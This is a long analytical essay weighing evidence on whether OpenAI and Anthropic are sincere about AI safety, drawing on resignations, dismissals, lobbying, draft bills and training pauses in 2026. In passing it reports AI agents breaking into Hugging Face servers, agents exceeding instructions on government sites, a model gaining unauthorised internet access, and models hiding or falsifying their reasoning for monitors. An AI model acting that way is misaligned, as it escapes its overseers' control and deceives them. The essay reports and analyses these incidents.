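Altman apologised after Vox published the terms. He said he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo then reported that documents leaked to Vox carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers, so he may have signed without noticing the clause. Even if he did, the agreements could have silenced people, since a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their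 equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested equity, but his refusal is no less significant, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his reputation is now tied to that warning, but few people would risk $2 million for a view they did not hold.

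Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he had gradually lost trust in its leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He also made a more specific claim, reported by Fortune (2024), that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. Drafts and internal messages could confirm or refute that claim.

Later that year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. If their complaint was accurate, the agreements would explain why. Outsiders still could not check an accusation without details, so the letter was better evidence about the agreements than about the dangers.

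### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. He left two months before any of his equity would have vested (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

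Coxon's warning is hard to dismiss as hype for his employer's products, because he gave up his stake in Anthropic's valuation by leaving early. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic did worse, but he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, which someone trying to protect that equity would be unlikely to do.

Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about the future effects of the pressure to race. He also said there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. Motivated reasoning might look like this from the inside, with people too ready to believe whatever makes stopping seem dangerous. But Coxon formed this impression over four months, and some fear of rivals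 may be well founded.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

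Hubinger knows Anthropic's alignment research far better than most people could, and his admission was awkward for someone in his position. He probably took a smaller risk than Coxon did, since his chief executive also talks publicly about catastrophe. The two men seem to estimate the danger similarly, so they must disagree about something else, perhaps whether a worried researcher does more good inside a frontier company or outside it. Each could have reached his answer sincerely.

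### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two had worked on the investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) give the employees' accounts.

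| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, in the employee's account | Employee's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which audited the incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not complete her request to remove it |
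| Mikita Balesni | The investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor | Putting safety before OpenAI's near-term corporate interests | He had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. The reason listed for Balesni is his own belief, and he does not say OpenAI told him this.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

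In a four-page letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking the concerns that The Information had reported in September about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

OpenAI has good reasons, including safety, to enforce rules on confidential information. Careless sharing could help attackers or let rivals copy dangerous methods. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But a company could use the same rules to punish dissent. Both explanations could be true if the three employees broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome staff.

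The dispute may be easier to settle than most, because records should exist. METR received Korbak's messages and could compare them with what the audit required, if its confidentiality terms allow. There should be a record of Wang's request to the IT department, and an independent reviewer could examine the materials that Balesni shared. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who had made similar mistakes.

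Without those records, the dismissals only slightly favour the employees' explanation. The two investigators had close knowledge of an embarrassing incident, which gives OpenAI a possible motive. But the three employees have a grievance, and they wrote their letter together, so they are not three independent witnesses. They did not choose to leave, so losing their jobs is not evidence of sincerity in the way that Coxon's resignation was. An earlier case is equally hard to interpret. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers in 2024, one of them from a safety team, and that it was unclear what they had leaked.

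### Anonymous fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown the models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits first.

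One strength of this evidence is that the sources were familiar with debates that outsiders cannot hear. Some of their claims are also specific. For example, they said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A reviewer with access to the models could test that claim.

The evidence is weaker on how widespread the fear is. If the two companies together employed 10,000 people (an invented figure), two dozen of them would be about one in 400. A journalist working on this subject is also more likely to hear from worried employees than from content ones. When the sources say "many", they could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. An anonymous survey of everyone who had worked with the models would be much better evidence.

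OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed one model's training to improve security. These replies do not contradict the employees, who were partly predicting what executives would do when a delay became expensive.

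### A petition that the companies endorsed

Four months earlier, employees had signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324.

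The signatories included Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the text. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported.

Both an employee who thought the company was behaving recklessly and one who agreed with management about everything could sign this petition, so a signature is almost no evidence of dissent. Signing was also unlikely to damage anyone's career at a company that had endorsed the text. Signers even accepted one of the companies' main reasons for carrying on, that competitive pressure prevents any of them from slowing down alone. They asked for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so a company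 could support the petition without slowing anything that summer.

Altman may not have weakened the text. OpenAI's staff may have persuaded their leaders, or the leaders may have already agreed with them. Early drafts would help show which happened. If a draft had asked the companies to slow down on their own and OpenAI had removed the request, the published text would understate how far some signatories disagreed with their employers.

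People's separate statements are a better guide to their own views than the petition. Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow the race. Alex Zhao, a research scientist there, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Both statements went further than the petition, but neither, as Axios reported them, called on OpenAI to stop alone.

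Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was encouraged that the petition could attract so much support. That support makes it harder for critics to dismiss concern about the pace of AI as a fringe view among the people building it. The companies also took a public position by endorsing the petition, and outsiders can compare that position with what the companies ask of legislators.

### Comparing departures with ordinary turnover

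Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months leading up to August 2024, according to Fortune. These departures may not all have been protests, because AI researchers often change jobs. In January 2026, for example, three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, left to rejoin OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). To judge how unusual a wave of departures is, outsiders need to know how many people would have left anyway.

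The figures below are invented, apart from the rough proportion of safety staff who left, which here covers a full year.

| | Safety team | Other research teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at the start of the year | 30 | 300 |
| Expected leavers at an ordinary rate of 15% | 4.5 | 45 |
| Actual leavers | 15 (50%) | 90 (30%) |

If each person on the safety team had a 15% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 15 people would be about 1 in 140,000. But the other teams also lost more people than usual, perhaps because the attempt to fire the chief executive had unsettled everyone. If each person on the safety team had instead had a 30% chance of leaving, the rate on the other teams, the chance would be about 1 in 60. It would be higher if people did not decide independently, as when a rival hires several colleagues at once or a team follows its manager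 out.

If safety researchers had left at the same rate as other teams, nine would have gone. The other six departures need an explanation specific to the safety team. Some of the six might have concluded that OpenAI was dangerous. Others might have left because their team had lost its influence, or because a rival offered them more chips for the same research. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he could not speak for everyone who resigned, though he suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was not ready for AGI.

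According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, though their exact reasons varied. One was Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who published a two-page resignation letter. A reader would need to check that these people objected to the same thing before counting their departures together.

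Counts of departures also leave out employees who stay despite similar fears, as Hubinger did, and staff surveys miss people who have already left because of their worries. Surveying a wider group of experts avoids part of this problem. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Worry about AI is therefore common among experts outside the companies too, though the question was about the technology, not whether a particular company should release a particular model.

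### Disagreement does not show bad faith

Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon had all worked inside these companies, and at least two of them risked or gave up a great deal of money when they left. A company therefore cannot fairly say that only uninformed outsiders reject its reasoning. But a resignation by itself does little to show whether leaders sincerely believe their safety argument for deployment or are using it as cover. Informed people can disagree sincerely about a technology whose worst effects nobody has yet observed, so some employees would resign even if the leaders were sincere. Some would also resign if they noticed that the leaders were using the argument as cover.

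Even Coxon, one of the harshest critics, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He may be right both that the leaders are sincere and that they are acting irresponsibly.

Employees can tell outsiders more about a company's motives when they reveal something it did. OpenAI refused chips to a team whose work it had called critical to its mission, and it threatened the equity of people who might have complained. Sincere leaders could have done either out of confusion or haste, but both acts are easier to explain if safety mattered less to them than they said. Coxon reported nothing comparable at Anthropic, so his resignation gives less reason to doubt that its leaders mean what they say. In OpenAI's case, the reasons executives gave one another for refusing the chips would be better evidence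 of motive than further resignations.

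## Public calls for regulation compared with lobbying

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a petition whose signatories accepted that competition stops any one developer from slowing down alone. A company that believes this should welcome a law that slows its rivals too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would lose $10 billion in sales by delaying a model while its competitors released theirs, but only $2 billion if a law delayed everyone. The law would remove $8 billion of the loss, and so most of the company's stated reason for not waiting. If the company lobbies against the law anyway, either it is unwilling to lose even $2 billion or it has some other objection.

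A company that calls for regulation may well have a good reason to oppose a particular bill. The bill might not cover the competitors that matter, or might require paperwork that doesn't improve safety. A company that fears a race has reason to want some binding rule, but it need not accept every bill. Opposing one bill is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, but opposing each bill in turn while calling for regulation in general is harder to excuse. Supporting a bill can also carry little risk for a company that expects it to fail.

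### Licences in Washington and the AI Act in Brussels

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke licences. The next month, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The officials were considering whether to class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would have imposed strict duties. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but gave their developers some separate duties.

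OpenAI told Time that the officials had asked for its views. It had also sent the paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and it is consistent to think that GPT-3 needs few rules but much stronger models need licences. Altman's conduct in May 2023 is harder to reconcile with his call for regulation. He asked for licences in the United States, where no bill would have imposed them. Within days, he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was close to becoming law. He soon withdrew the remark.

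In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. By then OpenAI's public position was closer to its lobbying, so comparing the two reveals less than asking why he changed his mind. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had many more products for a licensing agency to delay than in 2023.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

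SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophes. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. OpenAI endorsed several federal bills that summer, including one to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent, but none would have imposed comparable duties on developers.

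In July, Anthropic asked legislators for changes to the bill, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting penalties for poor precautions that had not yet led to harm. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei described this effort in a post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He had concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternative structures and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also recalled that an investor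 had made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

This account comes from an interested party, two years later, and outsiders cannot check the private conversations. The public letters are consistent with it, but also with a company that only wanted a weaker law. Anthropic's support for the bill after getting its changes, though cautious, counts in its favour, because it could have found new objections instead.

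SB 53, which California passed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that another large company would at least stay neutral. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI may have learned from the incident or may have needed to repair its reputation, and the timing fits either explanation.

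### Money for campaigns

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, with more than $100 million in pledges. It favours a single national framework and opposes separate state rules. That November it named Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier AI safety bill, as its first target. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes this part of its work as countering Leading the Future.

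Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI can fairly say that he did not commit the company. But large donations are better evidence of what a senior executive wants than a speech is. A desire for national rules would better explain his support for Leading the Future if the group had also backed a federal bill with strict duties than if it had spent its money only on stopping state laws. Anthropic's donation fits its public position, though it also gave the company some influence over which safeguards those candidates would favour.

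### Mandatory reviews in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to assess leading developers' models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the findings would be public but that the state could not use them to halt development. Illinois already required an annual audit, mainly of whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge the danger independently of those guidelines.

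Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said that the proposal's frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people, and asked states to follow Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* groups Google with OpenAI.

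Bores accused OpenAI of going further. Axios reported in September that he pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, and said technology companies had long paid lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite of what the companies said in public. Bores has reason to distrust OpenAI, whose president had helped fund a campaign against him. But OpenAI argued openly against the Massachusetts reviews, so that part of the charge does not depend on his word. Showing that it had tried to defeat audits altogether would require the amendments its lobbyists proposed.

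Fowler's analogy is also a weaker objection than it sounds. If nobody knows whether the engine is dangerous, checking the brake lights will not help. OpenAI's point about delay is better, because a review that finds nothing could still hold up a useful defensive model. OpenAI could have addressed this by proposing a quick route for such models while keeping the independent reviews for the rest.

On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says this is the first time OpenAI has supported such a federal mandate. The endorsement is evidence against the view that OpenAI rejects all outside checks. However, the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, potentially including the Massachusetts reviews. OpenAI had published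 its own federal proposal in the spring or early summer, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it described the override of state law in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Outsiders could learn a lot from whether OpenAI would still support federal audits if Congress removed the override.

By early December, the two chambers were still negotiating the Massachusetts provision. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version doesn't include independent reviews and that the provision will fail unless both chambers agree by 5 January.

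### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic supported the stricter side in Massachusetts while circulating a federal bill that safety advocates found too weak. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company published its proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, at the same time. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that put the framework into legislative language.

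Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main terms:

- **Evaluators.** Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
- **Blocking a model.** Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.
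- **State laws.** The bill would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules once the states had lost much of their power to regulate.

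The court procedure drew the most criticism. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it was under existing law, partly because the draft also restricted state legislatures and courts.

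Whether a model can be sold can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe. If Commerce must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, the model stays on sale. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it stays off the market, because a 70% chance of safety is nowhere near enough. Amodei's June statement that government should block models that do not meet high safety standards suggests putting the burden on the developer, whereas the leaked draft put it on Commerce.

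Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, so the draft did more than remove requirements the company might dislike.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replying to the criticism. Cimino said a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in bill form, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He said the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended a meaningful role for the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model could be abused. He called the wording on state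 laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. He thought the government's ad hoc action over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that it already had this power in practice, but that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be better. Hashim also traced the draft to Anthropic's conflicts with the government, and saw it as the company protecting itself. A fear of arbitrary officials can be both self-interested and reasonable, but it supports a quick appeal as much as it supports making Commerce go to court before acting.

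In December Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and making the override too broad. He had not read the text himself, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He also argued that officials who must justify a decision to a court may be stricter in practice than officials with unlimited discretion, who can approve things carelessly. That could be true of an agency that approves models before release, but under the draft a model would go on sale unless Commerce acted.

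If Amodei had not read the draft, he cannot personally have designed it to contradict his essays, though the people who wrote it may have. He had spent weeks on SB 1047 but gave much less attention to this draft, which could have shaped national law. In his December post, he supports legislation with five elements, including mandatory testing and evaluators with the same access as employees, and says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. But he was not sure that Anthropic would draft legislative language again. A less formal framework might work better with Congress, but critics would find it harder to check whether the company had kept Cimino's promise.

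### Telling reasons from pretexts

Companies commonly defend opposition to a bill on three grounds, and each predicts different conduct from a pretext.

| Reason given | Conduct that supports it | Conduct that suggests a pretext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bill is badly drafted | The company proposes wording that is as strict and backs the bill once legislators adopt it | Each amendment brings a new objection |
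| National rules are better than many state ones | The company works for equally strict federal duties and accepts state laws until they exist | It seeks the override first and the duties later |
| A trade association opposed the bill, not the company | The company disagrees publicly before the vote | It stays silent and benefits from the result |

The case for national rules has substance. The policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt argued, as reported in the libertarian magazine Reason, that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could even make models harder to understand. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures produce independent ideas, and would have Congress set a minimum for the largest risks. The Institute for Law & AI noted before the 2026 midterm elections that Republicans who wanted to freeze state laws through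 an ordinary bill would need a deal with several Democratic senators. A company could therefore dislike overriding state laws and still accept it as part of a deal that creates federal duties.

Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 fits the innocent explanation in the first row fairly well, though its amendments did weaken the bill. OpenAI's conduct fits less well, because it asked for federal rules instead but backed federal bills that lacked similar duties. Its support for the FRONTIER Act in 2026 is closer to what a sincere believer in national rules would do, but the override still needs testing.

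Anthropic has twice taken a position on state law that a company seeking light rules would probably have avoided. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In 2026 the company backed the Massachusetts reviews against its main rivals. Both positions count for more than its general statements and make the leaked draft harder to explain as settled policy, though they do not make the draft itself stronger.

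### Do companies want rules that burden smaller rivals?

Some critics suspect the companies of wanting too much regulation. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's own interests, for instance by obtaining rules that keep competitors out. The simplest way to keep them out is through rules that impose fixed costs. Suppose each outside review costs $5 million (an invented figure) and a company needs three a year. The total of $15 million is 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 15% for one earning $100 million.

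The bills give this suspicion limited support. The Massachusetts provision applies only to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), so the smaller company in the example would pay nothing. SB 1047 exempted models that were cheap to train, and Altman told senators in 2023 that he did not want licensing to slow small start-ups. The largest companies also fought SB 1047, which would be odd if they had seen it as protection from competitors. Amodei says he read economic theory on capture while working on that bill and concluded that capture happens in some industries, but that critics' application of the theory to AI makes little sense. He is not a neutral judge, but the thresholds support him on this point.

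A company just above a threshold could still suffer. The same reviews would take 2.5% of revenue at a company with $600 million a year. A rule can also cost one large company less than another. Anthropic had committed itself to evaluators with employee-like access before Amodei, in his November essay, proposed making them compulsory, so a law requiring them would demand more change from competitors that had made no such commitment. A company might want that law because it believed in the practice or because it wanted its rivals to bear the same expense. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

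Capture can also mean influencing who evaluates the companies. Evaluators who certify themselves and depend on fees from the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient, even if no law excludes competitors. The leaked draft is better evidence for this kind of capture than for a plan to burden small firms.

The companies may benefit from calling for regulation even if Congress never passes any. In September 2026, experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules as they prepared to sell shares (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI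 pointed to its recent pause in training.

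## Models held back and training paused in 2026

The training pause that OpenAI cited in its defence was one of several delays in 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic attributed to safety. Leaders of both companies also urged the whole industry to slow down. Critics suspected a publicity motive, because both companies were preparing to sell shares. A delay can be stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech, but only if the company lost something by delaying.

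### What each delay cost

In the table, pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

| Decision | Dates in 2026 | What the company lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos | From April, with wider release of such models in June | Sales to most customers |
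| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Training time |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days of work on those models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Sales of an improved model until GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, announced 30 November | A later start on that model |

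Limiting Mythos was probably the most expensive of these decisions. To keep attackers from using the model, Anthropic gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners. Amodei counts the delay from February, which makes it about four months. By 2026 Anthropic had a large business and a good idea of how much revenue it was giving up, whereas in 2022 it could only guess what its unreleased chatbot might earn. But withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell also attracts attention, and a shortage of chips might have forced Anthropic to limit access anyway. Records of its spare computing capacity that spring would show whether it could have served everyone.

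OpenAI's August pause began with doubts about its unreleased Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities, and it was slowing work on the model, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gave the break-in at Hugging Face as a second reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

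Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own product an unwelcome rating, but customers were using Astra by 11 September, so the rating did not keep it off the market for long.

The public learned of the September pause on the 25th. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different cause, a research model that had gained limited internet access. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have paused training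 because of both problems.

The pause lasted 11 days, by the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI announced on Friday 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning, now with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That was four weeks after the pause was announced, so the time between the announcements overstates the length of the pause.

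OpenAI may also have lost less from the September pause because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing training because it can use the chips to serve paying customers. This cannot explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch. If OpenAI reopened Pro subscriptions while training was stopped in September, that would suggest it had moved chips from training to serving customers.

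OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model customers would probably have liked. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives, which was useful timing if OpenAI wanted to look careful. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. OpenAI's loss was modest, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and a successor followed within about two months.

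Amodei disclosed Anthropic's pretraining delay himself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a 90-day lead, and OpenAI's 11 days is about an eighth.

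Amodei also said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, since a company that cared only about its image would also stop training after an embarrassing incident. Suppose that after such an incident 90% of sincere companies would pause and 70% of image-conscious ones would, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If nothing had gone wrong, the figures might be 40% and 10%, for a ratio of 4. (All four percentages are invented.)

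However, the higher ratio applies only if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start. As with its chatbot in 2022, outsiders cannot tell whether the company made a sacrifice by waiting or was simply behind schedule. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check whether the chips and data were ready.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. The wait slows this research only a little, because staff can still use the previous model. If the company trained four such models a year, and each made the research 10% faster than the one before, the company would lose less than six days' worth of research over the 56 days of waiting. Amodei himself called the wait a small first step.

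### New calls to slow down

In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let AI developers pause. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was circulating by then, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, which suggests that governments should move faster. In September, he also proposed that AI developers slow down.

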